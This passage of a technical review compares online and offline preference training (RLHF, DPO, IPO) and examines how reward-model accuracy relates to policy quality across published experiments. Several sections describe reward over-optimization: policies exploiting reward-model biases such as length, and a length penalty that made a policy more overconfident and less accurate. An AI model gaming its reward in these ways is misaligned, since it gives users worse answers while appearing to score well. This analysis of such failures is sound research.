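Best-of-n selection is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. The policy stays fixed, so it can't shift towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and only the order of the scores affects which response is selected. With 16 responses, the KL divergence from the original policy is just 1.8 nats. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but not always for reinforcement learning.

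PPO, the online method, had no clear lead over DPO with most of the decent reward models in this experiment, though it did beat DPO with the best one. The tasks mainly measure correct answers and instruction following, so PPO could still have a larger lead in win rate.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained one base model separately with several reward models and had people vote on the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena. Among strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. They also built a benchmark from 16,038 human comparisons and from questions with checkable answers. All 32 responses to a question come from the same model, so the reward model can't rely on differences in style between models. On a set of coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of choices grew, so over-optimization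 can occur even without training the policy.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have similar scores on three benchmarks. Each served as the reward model for a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which fits the findings of Malik and colleagues, though a single pair of judges can't establish the cause. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, claims that accuracy on its own pairs predicts the results of best-of-n selection and PPO much better than accuracy on other benchmarks does. Accuracy may therefore be a useful guide when the test pairs resemble the policy's task.

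### Where the errors fall

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reward model's errors by their effect on reinforcement learning. The familiar harmful error is a high reward for a bad response. An error is usually harmless if the policy almost never produces the response, or if the mistaken reward is below the policy's average reward and training therefore still makes the response less likely. The exception is an error on the best response, which needs a high reward for training to find it.

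Some errors speed up training. Suppose the policy produces the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time, and many different bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training changes each response's score by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average:

- For the best response, this is 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014.
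- For the mediocre response, it is 0.30 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37.

The mediocre response's score rises 26 times as fast as the best one's, and the best response initially becomes less likely. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best response's score then rises by about 0.02, while all the others fall slightly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error grows without limit as the best response's initial probability approaches zero. The proof treats responses as unrelated. If learning the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely, the error may have no benefit.

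They used this idea to define a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores the rejected responses below the policy's average. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in true reward, again as scored by ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results can't rule out a moderate relationship. They do show that neither measure is reliable for choosing among reward models.

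Errors also depend on the size of the margins between rewards, which accuracy ignores. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.5. If their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, RLHF's ideal policy produces the second response 42% of the time. If the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, it produces that response 13% of the time. The two reward models rank every pair identically, so they have the same accuracy. But if the second response is fluent but wrong, only the reward model that scores it 0.1 leads to an acceptable policy.

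Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a correction to the rewards can replace one error with another that is harder to detect. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their original levels. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, including accuracy, can always distinguish this outcome from a successful correction. The length penalty in DICE raised win rates, but win rates alone wouldn't reveal such a side effect.

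As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose examining responses from policies that have been optimized against the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains more generally that good predictions on the training distribution don't guarantee good behavior on the distribution that the optimized policy creates.

A labeller's average accuracy on stored pairs therefore matters mainly as a minimum requirement. Beyond that minimum, the labeller's value depends on whether its errors fall on responses the policy is likely to produce, and whether they favor a trait, such as length, that the policy can exploit. In reinforcement learning, it also depends on whether the labeller's margins separate the policy's current responses. The labeller's training data and base model should also suit the policy. An explicit reward model can have an advantage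 in each of these respects, but being explicit does not guarantee one. Lin and colleagues found that replacing an implicit labeller with an explicit one improved the policy. In the DICE experiments, keeping the implicit labeller and correcting its bias toward long responses led to a larger improvement.

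## Experiments that change the sampling or the task

An online policy trains on different responses from an offline one, in a different order and with different labels, and those responses stay close to what it currently generates. Tang and colleagues varied these features in their simulation, where a golden model labels the stored pairs and a smaller proxy labels the fresh ones. Swamy and colleagues also varied the task, and they explain the online advantage differently.

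### Replaying an online run in random order

An online policy learns from responses generated by thousands of successive versions of itself. A fixed dataset may lack this variety, which would disadvantage offline training no matter how accurate the labels are. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's label, and trained offline policies on the saved pairs.

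If the pairs stay in their original order, an offline policy that starts from the same supervised model should go through exactly the same updates as the online one. Tang and colleagues tested this and found that small mismatches (one or two missing batches, or the same text split into different tokens) made the learning curves diverge drastically. Once they removed these mismatches, the training statistics of the two runs agreed to within about 0.1%, apart from a slow drift towards the end, and the final policies performed similarly.

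They then shuffled the order of the pairs, keeping the prompts, responses and labels the same. They tried several learning rates and values of β, but training on the shuffled pairs was still little better than ordinary offline training and left a significant gap to the online policy. The exception was the Chatbot Arena data, where shuffling brought the offline policy much closer to the online one.

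Order probably matters because pairs from late in the run contain two responses that the starting policy almost never produces. If such a pair comes first, training widens the margin between responses that are both far from what the policy writes. In the original order, the policy regularly produces similar responses by the time it trains on the pair, so widening the margin directly changes its output.

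Tang and colleagues designed the replay as a test of coverage, but it also bears on label accuracy.

| Training data | Source of the responses | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online run | Current policy | Proxy | Highest win rates |
| Shuffled replay | The same responses in random order | The same proxy labels | Well below the online run, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Stored pairs | Original dataset | Golden model | Below the online run |

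Offline training on the stored pairs had already done worse than online training, despite its better labels. The replay used exactly the same labels as the online run and also did worse on most of the datasets. Together, these results suggest that label accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap in this simulation. The replay is also evidence against the narrower idea that online training succeeds simply by passing on what the proxy has learned about fresh responses. The shuffled dataset contains every judgment the proxy made during the run, but a policy trained on all of them still usually did worse than the online one.

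This inference doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because a proxy that mislabelled most fresh pairs would ruin the online run too. On Chatbot Arena, the proxy's labels on varied responses may have been enough by themselves.

### Good responses and nearby responses

Shuffling moves some of the weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. More generally, offline training might suffer because the stored responses are mediocre. The strong-policy dataset that contradicted the theory of offline IPO is evidence against that explanation. The online policy generated both responses in each pair after 4,000 steps, and the golden model labelled them, but offline training on these pairs barely improved on the supervised model, even after 20,000 steps and a search over learning rates.

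Two further datasets separate the quality of the responses from their distance to the starting policy. In one, each pair contained a response from the starting policy and one from the online policy after 800 steps. In the other, each pair contained a response from the online policy after 800 steps and one after 4,000 steps. The original pairs are a fourth case, and they resemble two samples from the starting policy because the supervised model had trained on both responses in each pair.

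| Responses in each pair | Close to the starting policy | Large contrast between them | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Both | No | Among the best |
| Starting policy and 800 steps | One | Yes | Among the best |
| 800 steps and 4,000 steps | Neither | Yes | Worse |
| 4,000 steps and 4,000 steps | Neither | No | Worse |

Having at least one response from the starting policy helped most. A large contrast between the two responses didn't help by itself. Neither of the two better datasets consistently beat the other across the four tasks.

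These results are stronger evidence about label accuracy than the replay is, because the golden model labelled all four datasets with the same accuracy. The differences between the resulting policies must therefore come from the responses. Response quality can't be the reason either, since the datasets with weaker responses produced the better policies.

Tang and colleagues suggest that nearby responses make the data on-policy at the start of training, so the policy can make at least one solid improvement. This agrees with the earlier calculation for pairs the policy has just generated.

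### Imitating the winner

As noted earlier, a policy can lower the IPO loss while making both responses less likely. To find out whether this behavior causes the gap, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with the best-of-2 loss, which ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one:

maximize the average of log π(y_w|x)

For pairs that the policy has just generated, this pushes the policy in the same average direction as a contrastive loss, at half the strength:

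E[∇ log π(y_w|x)] = 2∇W

where W is again the probability of beating a frozen copy of the policy. Any difference between the two losses in online training should therefore come from noise, regularization and step size.

The online policy still outperformed the offline policy on two of the three datasets in this experiment. On Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well as online training, and slightly better at large KL divergences. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the preferred response may be enough for that dataset.

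With the best-of-2 loss, unlike with IPO, replaying the online data in shuffled order matched the online run quite well over the range of KL divergence that these policies reached. The variety of the responses therefore explains more of the gap here than it did with IPO, and their order explains less.

The form of the loss plausibly explains this. A contrastive loss constrains only the relation between two responses' probabilities, so a policy can learn to rank two good responses from late in the run without learning to produce either. Best-of-2 raises the probability of the winner, so the policy learns to write the winning responses regardless of the order in which they arrive. However, it also trains the policy to imitate the winner when both responses are poor.

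The match doesn't make the replay a practical substitute for online training. Someone has to complete the online run first to collect the data.

### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, with the same 770-million-parameter proxy. If offline training does worse only because small networks generalize poorly, the gap should close as the policy grows.

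Larger policies only partly closed the gap with online training. For each method and size, the 90th percentile of all the win rates was divided by the figure for online training. On two of the three datasets, the gap between the shuffled replay and the online run narrowed substantially as policy size increased, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed much more slowly. Chatbot Arena was again different, with online and offline policies performing about equally well at 3 billion parameters.

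Larger policies depend less on the order of the data, and coverage explains more of the remaining gap. The trend does not show whether offline training would eventually catch up. Because computing power was limited, Tang and colleagues also trained the larger models with smaller batches and fewer steps, so size was not the only difference between the models.

An 11-billion-parameter offline policy is as large as the golden model and 14 times as large as the proxy, and it learns from golden labels. If the gap arose because offline policies are weak classifiers, one might expect a policy this large to overtake an online policy that relies on the small proxy. The comparison is only suggestive, because a large policy isn't necessarily a better classifier than a small model that reads both responses together. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise the peak performance of online training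 and widen the gap again.

### Online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamentally important. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why it helps, since sampling adds no information about human preferences. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy by working backwards from complete responses, without sampling any.

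They sharpen the puzzle with a theorem that resembles Shi and colleagues' result for a reward model and a policy with the same limits. Leave out the reference policy, set β to 1, and let π̂ be the policy that offline training finds. With exact optimization, the learned reward is then log π̂(y|x), up to a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus H(π), which rewards varied output, then maximizes

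E[log π̂(y|x)] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

This is highest when π equals π̂, so the online route ends at the same policy as the offline route. Unlike the ideal case, the theorem does not require unlimited data or full coverage. A second version includes the reference policy, but requires the policy class to contain the best of all possible policies.

Swamy and colleagues tried to match these conditions in their experiments. They trained Pythia models on about 93,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same supervised checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, the starting policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The loss, settings and number of steps were the same as for offline DPO. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600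 prompts. The win rates are averages over three training runs and come from the revised version of the paper.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

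With the same number of steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 and 5.9 points. Sampling error on 600 prompts is about 2 points for a single run, so these gaps are probably real, though their size is uncertain. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added 9.6 points, while a second offline pass added 2.5.

Swamy and colleagues also scored policies on a combination of their fit to the human choices and their KL divergence from the reference policy, to check that the online policies weren't just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments. A round of online DPO improved this score too.

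The controls are nearly complete. The online pairs are the best and worst of 25 summaries, so they differ from the offline pairs in contrast as well as origin. When online DPO follows offline DPO, the reference policy also changes to the offline DPO policy, so the model can move further from the supervised one. The table doesn't compare policies at equal KL divergence.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues tested

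Regularization is one possible explanation for the online advantage. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues (2024) that offline methods need wider coverage than online ones to stay close to the reference policy. They accept that this contributes, but point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap, and that both of their procedures use the same regularizer. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss keeps a policy close to the reference only on its training responses, so the same formula can work well online and badly offline.

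Another possibility is that redundant data makes the best policy easier to find, just as extra numbers can make a Sudoku puzzle easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding prompts from the supervised dataset to the online round, which nearly tripled the training data. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one, both increases well within sampling error.

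Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. The human preference pairs compare summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the supervised 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries for each prompt and GPT-4o chose the better one. If varied data caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk on this dataset.

| Training on the narrower dataset | Win rate |
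|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 56.8% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 58.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 65.2% |

Running online DPO after offline DPO still added 8.4 points, which Swamy and colleagues take as evidence against this explanation. But when online DPO started from the supervised model, it beat offline DPO by only 2.0 points, down from 6.4 with the original pairs. They find this unsurprising, since both procedures train on summaries from the same model and differ mainly in the source of the labels.

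This comparison bears on the second claim. GPT-4o labelled the offline pairs and also judged the final summaries, so the offline labels were closer to the judge's preferences than the reward model's labels could be. When the stored responses came from the starting policy, a single online round lost most of its advantage. A large gain appeared again once the policy had moved away from that starting point and written new responses. Both results fit Tang and colleagues' finding that the data's closeness to the current policy matters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the last row involves twice as many training steps and the narrower dataset has no two-pass offline control.

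Swamy and colleagues also tested whether explicit reward models generalize better. They compared an explicit model with two policies used as classifiers, one trained with ordinary DPO and one without a reference policy. The explicit model predicted held-out choices best and the DPO policy worst. They then used each classifier to pick the best of n summaries from supervised and DPO policies. As n grew, the win rates of the selected summaries followed the same order.

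This supports the first claim on fresh responses as well as stored ones, but the classifiers didn't have equal training. The explicit model used ten times the policies' learning rate and half their batch size, so it took twice as many steps in its single pass. Swamy and colleagues chose the policies' lower learning rate because it produced better DPO policies, not better classifiers. Their main measure, the likelihood of the held-out choices, also depends on the size of the reward margins as well as how the responses are ranked.

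### A simple verifier narrows the search

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues' tests did not rule out starts from the idea that many answers are easier to check than to find. They call the reward model a verifier and the policy a generator, and give the example of a maze. A reward model needs to learn that paths which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy needs to learn the best direction from every cell. Learning the first may take far fewer comparisons than learning the second.

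This doesn't yet explain the gap, because the reward model and the policy use the same large network and can represent equally complicated functions. The argument therefore also relies on evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is much larger than necessary. It then runs as follows:

1. The reward model finds a simple reward that fits the preference pairs.
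2. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal for that reward.
3. The online route therefore considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while the offline route has to choose among all policies.

A smaller search requires less data. A second theorem shows that offline training restricted to those policies would give the same result as the online route, provided that the policy class contains them. The only obvious way to impose this restriction is to fit a simple reward model and then optimize a policy against it.

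DPO still faces the difficulty of learning a generator, even though its policy is also called a reward model. It learns the policy's next-token scores directly, and, as in Shi and colleagues' analysis, those scores must reflect everything that might follow.

This explanation partly overlaps with the accuracy hypothesis. It predicts that explicit reward models will classify better from limited data, and it includes their quality as part of the reason for better policies. But it also gives the search a role. If it's right, improving an offline policy's classification of stored pairs wouldn't be enough, because many policies fit those pairs and most aren't optimal for a simple reward.

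Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write by using reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to select summaries from policies of 1.4 and 6.9 billion. The larger policy gave better results, but the size of the reward model made little difference. This is consistent with a simple verifier, but noisy labels or too few preference pairs could also have kept a larger reward model from doing better.

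They also trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. In the original version of the paper, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout. Their explanation predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would fully determine the policy. They interpret the constant gap as a sign that even the full dataset is far too small. That is possible, but a constant gap doesn't help distinguish their explanation from others.

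### Making generation and verification equally hard

A more demanding prediction is that online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging a response is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks and used the 1.4-billion-parameter model for both.

The first experiment simplifies the policy. When a response is one token long, there is no sequence to plan, and a reward for each token translates directly into a policy. The experiment approximated this with two-word summaries, limited to 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries, and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. The supervised model won 6.3% of the comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. A further round of online DPO raised DPO's win rate to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

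The second task complicates the reward by using ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model sees the reference. A perfect verifier would have to know the reference for every post, and a model that knew it could copy it out, so generation and verification are about equally hard. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358. Online training gave no benefit, although the second offline pass shows that some improvement was still possible.

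Both results match the explanation's prediction, and it counts in the explanation's favor that it led to these tests. But each task also changes something else. Two-word summaries have far fewer possible wordings than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and the policy has less room to drift away from the data. The coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller gap.

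The ROUGE-L result may have an even simpler cause. A reward model without access to the reference may be inaccurate at scoring how closely a summary matches it. The online policy would then have learned from poor labels, and the accuracy hypothesis would predict the result. Measuring how accurately the reward model ranked fresh summaries on each task would help separate these explanations. A better test would shorten the responses without changing coverage, or make the reward more complicated while keeping the reward model's accuracy the same.

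### The objection from perfect classifiers that can't generate

Razin and colleagues' theorem and Hamiltonian cycle experiment rule out one part of this account as a general explanation. That part is Swamy and colleagues' claim that a policy used as a classifier predicts held-out choices less well because it has to learn a more complex object, equivalent to a generator.

The objection leaves the other part of the account standing. Two different questions are involved:

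- Why do implicit rewards often classify less accurately than explicit ones? Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens.
- Why does online training find better policies? Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a search that considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between generation and verification may underlie the difference in performance between DPO and RLHF, but deny that it explains the difference in classification accuracy. They suggest that DPO's reliance on superficial wording may be another cause of its weaker policies.

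The Hamiltonian cycle experiment illustrates why the questions need different evidence. Offline training produced policies that were excellent classifiers but generated no valid routes. A restricted search is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but the experiment included no online training. An online policy that started from a similar point might also have found no valid routes for a reward model to recognize.

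The replay experiment poses a separate problem for the search explanation. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset contains the proxy's labels for a wide range of responses, so it should reveal most of any simple rule the proxy had learned. If having that rule were enough, the order of the pairs shouldn't matter, but with the IPO loss it did on most datasets. The theorem by Swamy and colleagues assumes that the second stage finds the best policy exactly, while a real training run has to get there in a limited number of steps. Both accounts could be right if the reward model supplies a good target and on-policy sampling makes it reachable, though neither paper tests this.

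### How fresh the responses need to be

Semi-online training falls between using a fixed dataset and sampling continuously. The policy generates new responses only occasionally and trains on each batch for a while. This is more efficient than continuous sampling because generating text and updating the model can run separately. If online training works better because its responses are close to the current policy, slightly old responses should work almost as well as new ones.

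Tang and colleagues found some support for this by shuffling the replayed data to different degrees. With a little shuffling, the policy did about as well as the online run at the same KL divergence. With more shuffling, performance stayed level at first, then dropped significantly. Exact on-policy sampling is therefore unnecessary, at least in this simulation. The test differs slightly from semi-online training because shuffled data also include responses from slightly later policies, which a real training run couldn't have.

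The "online" DPO of Swamy and colleagues is closer to semi-online. To save computation, they sampled all the summaries in one batch from the starting policy and didn't refresh them during training, so the leads of 6.4 and 5.9 points over offline DPO came from a single round of sampling. Similarly, in the two-round experiment by Lin and colleagues, the first round with the explicit labeller added 3.5 points and the second added only 0.3.

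Very infrequent sampling can therefore produce a large gain. Neither experiment included a policy that sampled continuously under the same conditions, so the two don't show what share of the full online advantage one or two rounds can recover. Results on Swamy and colleagues' narrower dataset suggest that this share depends on the stored data. When the original pairs came from the starting policy, sampling again from that policy added little, and the larger gain came from sampling after the policy had changed.
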